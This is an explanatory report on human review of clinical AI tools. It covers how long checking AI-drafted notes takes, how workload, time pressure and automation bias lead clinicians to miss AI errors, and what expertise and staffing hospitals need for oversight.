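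| Visit note, simulation by Murray and colleagues | About 3 minutes, including pasting | No significant change in total time |
| Visit note, real clinics observed by Tan and colleagues | Less than 4.5 minutes | 0.8 minutes less at the computer, no significant change in total time |
| Nursing handover, Chen and colleagues | 1.0 to 2.2 minutes, perhaps not timed separately | 1 to 2 minutes saved per document |
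| Reply to a patient, New York | Not timed | About 20 seconds saved when staff used the draft |
| AI interview, g-AMIE | About 60% of a text consultation | About 40% saved, compared with earlier studies |

Three to four and a half minutes is a reasonable starting assumption for the time it takes to check a visit note. A physician with 20 notes a day would then need 60 to 90 minutes to check them. In the hypothetical clinic, each physician also needs 30 minutes for messages, which brings the total to between 90 and 120 minutes. Only 60 minutes are available, so the coverage ratio would be between 0.5 and 0.67.

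These are the times that clinicians spent, but the coverage ratio should use the time that a proper check takes. If the nurses in Taiwan confirmed some drafts after a glance, their average is too low to use for planning. Times from simulations may be too high, because doctors who know that researchers are filming them may read more carefully than usual. A hospital that plants errors to test its reviewers could get a better estimate by timing only the reviewers who find them.

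Net savings differ partly because drafts replace different amounts of work. The Taiwanese nurses had been gathering data from several record systems and typing it up, so a tool that did both could save a lot of time. A doctor who answers a message in two sentences has little typing to save and must now also read the draft. Savings also depend on whether the tool is integrated with the record system. The doctors in Toronto and Singapore had to copy each note across by hand, while the Taiwanese system filled in the form automatically.

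O'Kane and colleagues found that AI scribe studies with declared financial ties to the product reported time savings more consistently than those without. A company may be more willing to support a study at a hospital where its product already works well, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone distorted the results. But a hospital that bases its staffing on a vendor's best case will probably leave too little time for review.

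### Why edit counts cannot be turned into hours

Record systems usually keep both the AI's draft and the final version, so researchers can count changes much more easily than they can measure how long people spend checking. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final notes word by word for 200 visits at UCI Health in California, with 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They found 1,804 edits (855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions), grouped neighbouring edits into 713 units and coded what each unit was about. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the units, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Changes of wording or style were much less common.

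So the clinicians were mostly correcting or adding medical facts. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) summarises further reasons clinicians gave for their edits in interviews for a companion study. They said the scribe had transcribed words wrongly, attributed a remark to the wrong speaker, left things out or used wording that was too certain, and that some notes needed changes for billing or legal reasons.

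Edit counts don't show how long clinicians spend checking notes. The UCI notes had about nine edits each, which would take 45 seconds per note at five seconds per edit, or four and a half minutes at 30 seconds per edit. Both rates are plausible, because a clinician can replace "pain" with "myalgia" in a moment but may have to look up a dose in the patient's medication list. The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so nine is not the average for all AI-drafted notes. Wang and Wang also conclude that nobody should convert edit counts into labour hours without measuring time.

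A German trial used a coarser measure, the number of times a senior doctor had to review a letter before approving it. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 27 junior doctors at the eye clinic of Freiburg's university hospital for a year, during which they wrote 15,615 discharge letters. As a doctor typed, the AI suggested how to finish the sentence, and the doctor could accept the suggestion or keep typing. Eleven doctors chose to use the tool. The other 16, including 13 who had tried it and given it up, were the comparison group.

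The average number of senior reviews per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among the AI users and from 1.27 to 1.23 in the comparison group, but the difference between these trends was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, since senior doctors would probably have rejected more letters if AI had introduced many more errors. But the researchers did not time the reviews, which could have become longer or shorter without changing the count.

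The AI users' writing speed rose from 39.5 to 46.7 words a minute, while the comparison group's rose from 41.8 to 44.4. These speeds don't measure checking time. Heilmeyer and colleagues stopped the clock at the last keystroke to avoid counting phone calls and conversations with patients, so they also left out any time a doctor then spent silently reading the letter through. They say their results are not direct evidence of less time spent per document.

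The largest of these studies inferred how much clinicians would edit AI drafts but did not observe any editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than they would need to write their own. In the underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used about 144,000 of those conversations to train models. They scored the drafts on much smaller sets, including one of 300 real messages to which paid clinicians had written ideal replies.

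For each message, the researchers had language models draft a reply and another model match it against the clinician's. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. Recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combine them into a single score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

and treat it as the expected reduction in editing work, on the assumption that adding and deleting text take equal effort. On the 300 messages, three small models without special training had an average precision of 0.07, a recall of 0.26 and a score of 0.10. The researchers' own training method raised the score to 0.14.

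Deleting is usually much quicker than writing, though. Suppose a draft contains the two sentences that the doctor wants and 20 that they don't. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.09 and its score is 0.17, yet the doctor can delete the extra sentences in a few seconds. The score also assumes that the doctor will edit the draft to match the clinician's reply exactly, although many doctors would send a different but acceptable answer. But it leaves out the time needed to read all 22 sentences and decide which to keep. Checking and editing the draft could therefore take less or more time than the score implies.

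Dartmouth says that future work will measure how long doctors spend editing drafts. For now, its evidence on time comes from physicians who told Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Burdick guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians need to change less than 30% of the text.

The biggest gap in all of these counts is that they leave out reading time. A physician who reads a draft for three minutes and finds nothing wrong makes no edits, so the number of edits doesn't show whether a physician read the draft or signed it unread.

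## How clinical workload erodes careful review

A hospital may know how long a proper check takes and still not give clinicians that time on an ordinary day. Managers can fill the time AI saves with more patients. Interruptions can break up a check, and one clinician may have several tools to check. Work that doesn't fit into the day then moves into the evening or doesn't get done. The evidence for some of these problems is much better than for others.

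### Extra patients and evening work

In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe with 6,772 who didn't, across five US academic health systems. This is the study that Mass General Brigham summarised. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent an estimated 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They also had 0.49 more visits a week, an increase of 1.7%.

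Extra patients therefore took up some of the saved time, but probably not most of it. A clinician with three eight-hour clinic days a week would save about 40 minutes a week in the record system, and an extra half of a 30-minute visit would take up 15 of those minutes. The increase in visits is relative to the comparison group. Before adjustment, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 for clinicians with a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 for those without.

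The researchers did not track what clinicians did with the rest of the time. They suggest that clinicians may have spent some of it checking notes for accuracy, answering messages or reading records. If so, they used part of the time they saved for review without anyone telling them to.

Single-site studies disagree about whether physicians who use AI scribes see more patients. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found 0.80 more visits a week among physicians with a scribe at the University of California San Francisco. But that university was also one of Rotenstein's five sites, so the result doesn't independently confirm Rotenstein's findings. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, compared 125 scribe users with 478 other clinicians at the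 University of Chicago during a three-month pilot. Users spent 1.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment, but the number of visits did not change.

None of the five health systems made clinicians book more patients in return for a scribe. A clinic that did could lose the time saved, because one extra 20-minute visit a day takes longer than the 16 minutes of documentation that the scribe saves, and it produces another note to check. Clinicians may also choose to see more patients. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study at several centres, found that clinicians were more likely to agree that they could fit in extra patients if the need was urgent after using a scribe for 30 days. Burnout also fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, so they may simply have felt less stretched.

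Evening work was common before scribes were introduced. In Rotenstein's study, clinicians who later got a scribe were spending about three and a half hours in the record system outside their scheduled hours for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. With the scribe, this fell by an estimated 3.1 minutes, which could be chance, although some of the study's alternative analyses found a statistically significant fall. Pearlman and colleagues found no change in after-hours documentation. The 30-day study found a reduction, as did a 63-week evaluation by the Permanente Medical Group, which *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites.

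AI scribes don't seem to have pushed more work into the evening, and they may have reduced evening work slightly. We can't tell from the record logs how much of the remaining evening work is checking, because a doctor who now spends the evening correcting drafts instead of typing notes can have the same after-hours total.

Delay in finishing notes could matter even if the total time spent on them doesn't change. In the Chicago pilot, the typical clinician took an average of about 17 hours after a visit to close the record, with or without a scribe. Many clinicians were probably finishing notes that evening or the next day. By then they would remember less of the consultation and find it harder to notice a symptom missing from the draft. Pearlman and colleagues did not test this.

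### Interruptions and several tools at once

AI tools cause some of the interruptions. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, says in IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that alerts distract her while she is trying to concentrate. She says there are so many false alarms that it's hard to tell which alerts are accurate.

It is harder than one might expect to show that interruptions make people miss more errors. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments, none of which showed that interrupted doctors diagnosed worse. In the third, the researchers also put emergency medicine residents in Riyadh under growing time pressure, expecting this to hurt the most interrupted group. They recruited only 30 of the 62 residents they approached, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The residents were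 also diagnosing cases rather than checking AI output. Someone halfway through comparing a long draft with a patient's record may lose their place more easily, but that is a guess.

A nurse can work with many AI tools in one shift. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, AI Now Institute, November 2026) describes the night shift of Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines the experiences of real ones. Susan is checking on one patient when an alert from a virtual nurse sends her to another who might fall. Later she checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. By seven in the morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI technology.

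Wells and Park's research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief on their report. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United. In *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, Mills Rodrigo describes the union as more critical of AI than other US unions and says it wants hospitals to have more nurses instead of new technology. Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common the nurses' experiences are or to compare types of hospital.

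The AI Now Institute, which is openly critical of the industry, describes its health research as "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* and lists worker dignity and democratic accountability among its concerns. Wells and Park conclude that the "rapid, haphazard" introduction of AI puts nurses and patients at risk, and that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without saying who is responsible for errors.

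Some of the nurses' complaints are about Timpani, scheduling software that HCA Healthcare uses in more than 130 hospitals. The nurses said it had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. If they are right, one AI tool reduced the number of nurses available to check other AI tools. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members are not a valid measure of how well the software works, and that it has saved nurse managers a lot of time.

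HCA has a point about the numbers. The report is decent evidence that some nurses have to check several AI tools in one shift, but it doesn't show how many nurses do, how long the checks take or what they miss. The same is true of The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), in which call centre nurses say that AI and workplace surveillance put speed and cost savings ahead of quality. The nurses said this shortly before contract negotiations. Still, an employer that monitors how quickly nurses work gives them a reason to keep their checks short.

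### What 20 physicians missed

Clinicians can miss a lot even when they do review drafts. In a separate study from their simulation of AI scribes, Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

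Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. At least 13 missed any given error, and only one addressed all four. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child. This is probably the study Ratwani described to Healthcare Innovation, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

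Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that the physician found the error.

Nearly all of the physicians sent at least one faulty reply, yet in a survey afterwards, 95% said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use.

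This was a simulation, and physicians might take more care with real patients, whose histories they often know. Biro and colleagues also gave everyone the same workload, so the results can't show that busier physicians miss more. The results also don't show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made without AI. A physician who would have suspected a stomach bug anyway was not misled by the draft.

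### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice, for example by sending the outdated vaccine advice. An omission error is a failure to act because the AI didn't prompt the clinician to, such as not warning a patient about a possible blood clot because the draft didn't mention it.

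To show that the AI caused a mistake, researchers need to know how well the same people do without bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

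The effect isn't always this large. In a dermatology task reported in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice reduced correct decisions from 51% to 44%. In a meta-analysis covering tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, Lyell and Coiera found that faulty decision support made a wrong judgement 26% more likely.

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in Biro's study and 30% of the later mammograms. Clinical tools presumably make fewer errors, which would probably make vigilance decrement worse. Biro and colleagues suspect that vigilance decrement affected even the physicians in their study, since most of the drafts were fine.

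Some of this loss of vigilance may be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a physician becomes suspicious of 80% of drafts that contain an error and 10% of drafts that don't. If 20 drafts in 100 contain an error, the physician will be suspicious of 24, and 16 of those will contain one. If only two in 100 contain an error, the physician will be suspicious of about 11, and fewer than two of those will contain one. A physician who follows up every suspicion will then waste most of that effort, and will probably learn to ignore these suspicions and miss more of the remaining errors, despite being as skilled as before.

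This is only arithmetic, and neither Biro nor Dratsch varied the error rate to test it. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that language models' fluent, confident wording makes people trust them more than they should. It describes this as plausible but untested in the studies it reviewed.

### Experiments that vary the time available

These experiments show that people miss AI errors, but not that a heavy workload makes them miss more. To test that, researchers have to vary the workload or the time available. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied the time given to 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of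 the images.

Pathologists make these estimates because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour cells. The researchers used a threshold of 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, someone who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each.

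The countdown seemed to make these mistakes worse, though. The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Participants also relied more on the AI when short of time, across all AI-assisted estimates. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found that average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it.

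The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Among people who had been right and then saw a wrong AI estimate, the share who changed to a wrong answer must have been higher. But people estimating the same image twice will sometimes give different answers anyway, and there was no second round without AI to show how often. With only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a rise from, say, 7% to 10%.

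AI also reduced some of the effects of hurrying. The average error was 12.2 percentage points with the AI and the countdown, and 13.6 with neither. Hurried pathologists with AI therefore did at least as well as unhurried ones without it, so a shortage of time alone isn't a reason to remove the tool. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, and may react differently to a countdown on each one.

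Time pressure has larger effects in some studies where clinical questions are harder and nobody has AI advice. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions, then searched the medical literature and answered again. The researchers limited the time only for the second round. Correct answers rose from 30.7% to 41.0% under high time pressure, and from 36.1% to 64.7% under low time pressure. Participants under high time pressure gained about a third as much from searching. This matters for AI review because reviewers often need to look up a dose or guideline to check it in a draft.

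*The PERFORM Study* tested residents, doctors in specialist training, on obstetrics and gynaecology scenarios. They answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. Adjusting for question difficulty raised the timed score to 56.5%.

Outside medicine, evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on automation when they are hurried. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that they do when deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study with the same result and another in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Someone in a hurry might accept the machine's answer to save effort or ignore it because reading it takes time.

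Researchers have found that time limits can make clinical decisions worse and that they made pathologists rely more on AI. They have also measured small changes in visits and evening work after the introduction of AI scribes. But none of these studies tracked whether the same clinicians spent less time on checks as their workload grew, and then missed more errors. The claim that AI-related workload causes clinicians to miss more AI errors is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

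### Whether more time would fix the problem

People sometimes follow a wrong AI even when they have plenty of time, so lack of time is not the whole problem. Rosbach's participants did so as often without the countdown as with it, and some people in the heart-sound experiment did so despite unlimited replays.

Extra time also helps less past a certain point, which depends on the task. The face-matching paper cites a study in which people were right about 60% of the time when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% of the time with two seconds, but did no better with unlimited time. Another study it cites found that even professional face examiners did worse with two seconds than with 30.

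Review time is a poor measure of how good a review was. A pathologist normally estimates the percentage of tumour cells at a glance, so a ten-second check of an AI's estimate may be sound. A doctor can leave a draft note open for ten minutes while taking a phone call, then sign it unread. If a hospital rewards long review times, doctors may keep notes open longer without reading any more of them.

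At about 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read once. A doctor who signs it after five seconds can't have read it all, however expert they are. Review logs can therefore identify some notes that doctors signed without fully reading, but they can't show that the other notes were reviewed carefully.

Reviewers who feel confident have not necessarily reviewed carefully either. Rosbach's participants relied more on the AI when they felt more confident of their AI-assisted answer. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could also make them do worse when the AI is right. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, the people who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

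The physicians in Biro's study probably needed different things to catch the four errors. A second, slower reading might have caught the typo in the drug name. Recognising the child's ketoacidosis meant going back to the parent's message and rethinking the diagnosis, which takes time and a willingness to doubt a plausible reply. A physician who didn't know that the vaccine guidance had changed could have read the draft with the vaccine advice for ten minutes without finding anything wrong.

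## The expertise reviewers need, and where it is scarce

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an error they don't know enough to recognise. Overseeing clinical AI takes three kinds of expertise, and few people have all of them. Reviewers need clinical skill to judge whether an output is right for the patient, and knowledge of the particular tool to anticipate where it is likely to make errors. Measuring the tool's performance across thousands of patients and explaining any changes in it takes statistical and engineering skill.

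### One sepsis model, three kinds of knowledge

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, built by a company that sells record systems, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

Together with the model's 17% false alarm rate, these figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would flag 22 of those, miss 44 and raise 159 false alarms. A patient without an alert had about a 5% chance of sepsis, compared with just under 7% for all patients, so the lack of an alert offered little reassurance.

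A good ward doctor can examine a feverish patient and suspect sepsis with or without an alert. But the doctor can't discover the 33% figure at the bedside, because doctors see patients one at a time and a missed case produces no alert to question. Finding it takes analysts who can link alerts to later diagnoses, though they can't tell whether a particular patient has sepsis or a drug reaction.

If the model also had the flaw in AHRQ's example and underestimated risk outside intensive care, analysts could find this by splitting the results by ward. The finding would help patients only if ward nurses knew that a low score on their ward was weak evidence that a patient was well, and the nurses would still need clinical skill to decide which low-scoring patients were ill.

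Reviewers need specific medical knowledge to catch some errors. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way to review AI failures, includes an illustrative case in which an AI system relied on an incorrect outside source and missed the danger of taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly. A pharmacist would probably notice the error at once. A reviewer who didn't know the drug might look up the source, see that it matched the AI's advice, and approve it.

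Clinicians don't necessarily learn how a tool fails by using it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses so they could look where errors were likely. A physician reviewing 20 draft notes might similarly save time by knowing that an AI scribe often gets doses wrong.

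### Whether experience protects against AI errors

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases from a hospital in Seoul. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the false entries, and the least experienced one left them in.

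This is only one error, and if experience made no difference, the one physician who missed it would still be the least experienced one time in six. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same cases earlier, which may have made the invented procedure easier to spot. Their editing didn't improve everything. Raters who didn't know which notes were which scored the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness than the edited notes (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5), although the raters often disagreed.

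Controlled experiments give better evidence. The 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggested that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. Results from later studies are mostly consistent with this, but they differ on how much protection experience gives.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists in Munich to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. The AI's false alarms made three junior residents more suspicious but had no overall effect on the three most experienced readers. The residents recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms, but only nine when they read the same images without AI. The residents also gained the most from correct advice, finding 69% of real aneurysms without AI and all of them with it.

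In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Wrong estimates badly misled residents in their first three years. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did almost as well with wrong estimates as with right ones. But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so smaller errors might have misled the senior residents too.

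Experience gave much less protection in a Swedish study of ear infections. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 eardrum images to 259 doctors and medical students, first without AI and then with made-up AI advice that was wrong for three images. On those three, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points among doctors with at least 11 years' experience and by 18 among students. The experienced doctors were more accurate without advice, but with wrong advice they did only about as well as students with no advice.

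| Study | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Correct ratings, with right and then wrong advice | 79.7% to 19.8% | 82.3% to 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, brain scans | Vessels rated certainly normal, without AI and then with a false alarm | 63% to 23% | 63% to 63% |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrum images | Correct diagnoses, without AI and then with wrong advice | 35% to 17% | 56% to 36% |
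| Atman and colleagues, breast scan descriptions | Correct management, with right and with wrong advice | 77.3% to 45.3% | 90.7% to 89.3% |

The mammography and breast scan studies compared people's accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong with their accuracy when it was right. The drops they found therefore include people who would have been wrong without AI, and overstate how many the AI misled. Kim and Hedman used unaided readings as the baseline, which is a fairer test of harm, but Kim had only three readers in each group and Hedman had only three misleading images.

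Apparent evidence for a wrong answer can sway fully trained specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that cites its sources on 46 dermatology physicians, all but three of them past residency. When a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, physicians kept their answer 92% of the time if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but only 34.8% of the time (eight of 23 cases) if they thought at least one did. Physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for the AI's. Overall, the system raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

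Misleading advice does less total harm when the AI is rarely wrong. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting an AI error caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one in ten of its errors caused harm.

Experts can also err by rejecting correct advice from AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), found that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. A hospital that gives all its AI review to senior staff may therefore catch more of the AI's errors but lose some of its benefit.

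### Whether AI use weakens the skill needed to oversee it

To catch a polyp that the AI misses, an endoscopist has to spot it unaided. If routine use of AI weakens that ability, a hospital could lose expertise even while keeping all its staff.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

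The study was observational, so a change in patients or some other trend could explain part of the drop. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist adds that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but it could also partly reflect chance, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

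A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how many patients had at least one polyp of 5 mm or more detected. Experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The rates for inexperienced endoscopists were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between their rates before and after using AI was not statistically significant.

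Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital that uses AI every day, because its endoscopists have to catch the AI's misses while they are using it.

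The Norwegian study might also have missed a real loss. It excluded polyps under 5 mm, and a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found that AI's benefit was concentrated in adenomas under 10 mm, including many of the smallest. The experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian study also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection held up over three years of AI use, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists may improve with practice in that time, which could hide a loss.

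None of these studies measured how well endoscopists spot what the AI misses while they are using it. An eye-tracking study of breast screening came closer to measuring this. Among ten NHS readers, the median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% when they read the same scans with it. The drop was an immediate effect of having the AI on the screen, so it would occur even if the readers' underlying skill were intact.

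AI may also teach clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated AI Consult, which reviews a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns of possible errors. Over time, clinicians with the tool made fewer of the common mistakes even before it warned them. The AI itself identified the mistakes, so some clinicians may have learned to write records it would not flag. But clinicians at least still practise making decisions when a tool comments only afterwards.

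### Whether training improves error detection

The most direct test of AI training had discouraging results, but it doesn't show that training is useless. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course. The physicians could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases.

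Those physicians scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to Patel, who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 23 percentage points on those cases. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we don't know whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

General warnings may not help much either, since they don't identify which outputs to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable.

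*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes more practical training, including simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and a pause whenever the AI disagrees with what the clinician sees in the patient. It gives no evidence that this training works. It also recommends that clinicians form their own view first, which did not help overall in the heart-sound experiment.

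Clinical training may do more than training in AI to help reviewers resist a tool's errors. The senior residents in Atman's study had completed a breast imaging rotation and resisted the wrong estimates well. They also had more years of general experience, so we can't tell from the study which made the difference. A sensible next trial would compare reviewers who had practised finding one tool's typical errors with reviewers who hadn't, using cases where those errors had been planted.

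### The specialists a hospital needs

Training clinicians doesn't supply the statistical and engineering skills that overseeing AI requires. A hospital with a sepsis model needs a clinical informatician, someone trained in both medicine and record systems, to check that the model receives the right data and that its alerts reach the right nurse. A data scientist measures how many cases the model misses. A human factors specialist, who studies how people use equipment, watches what nurses do when most alerts are false. A safety officer investigates a missed case and looks for others like it. A lawyer checks that the contract lets the hospital see the vendor's test results and stop using the model.

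Reviewers may never see all the AI tools a hospital uses if each department buys its own. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a surgical society, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) warn that separate purchasing leaves blind spots in safety oversight. They call for central governance and for credentialing, in which a hospital confirms that clinicians are competent before they use a tool.

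A chief health AI officer could be responsible for this central work. The officer would keep a list of every AI tool, make sure each had trained reviewers and someone monitoring its results, and decide when to suspend one. The officer would need enough authority to overrule a department that wants to keep using a tool. One person is unlikely to have all the specialist skills, so the officer would also need a team. There is little evidence yet on whether hospitals with such an officer catch more AI errors.

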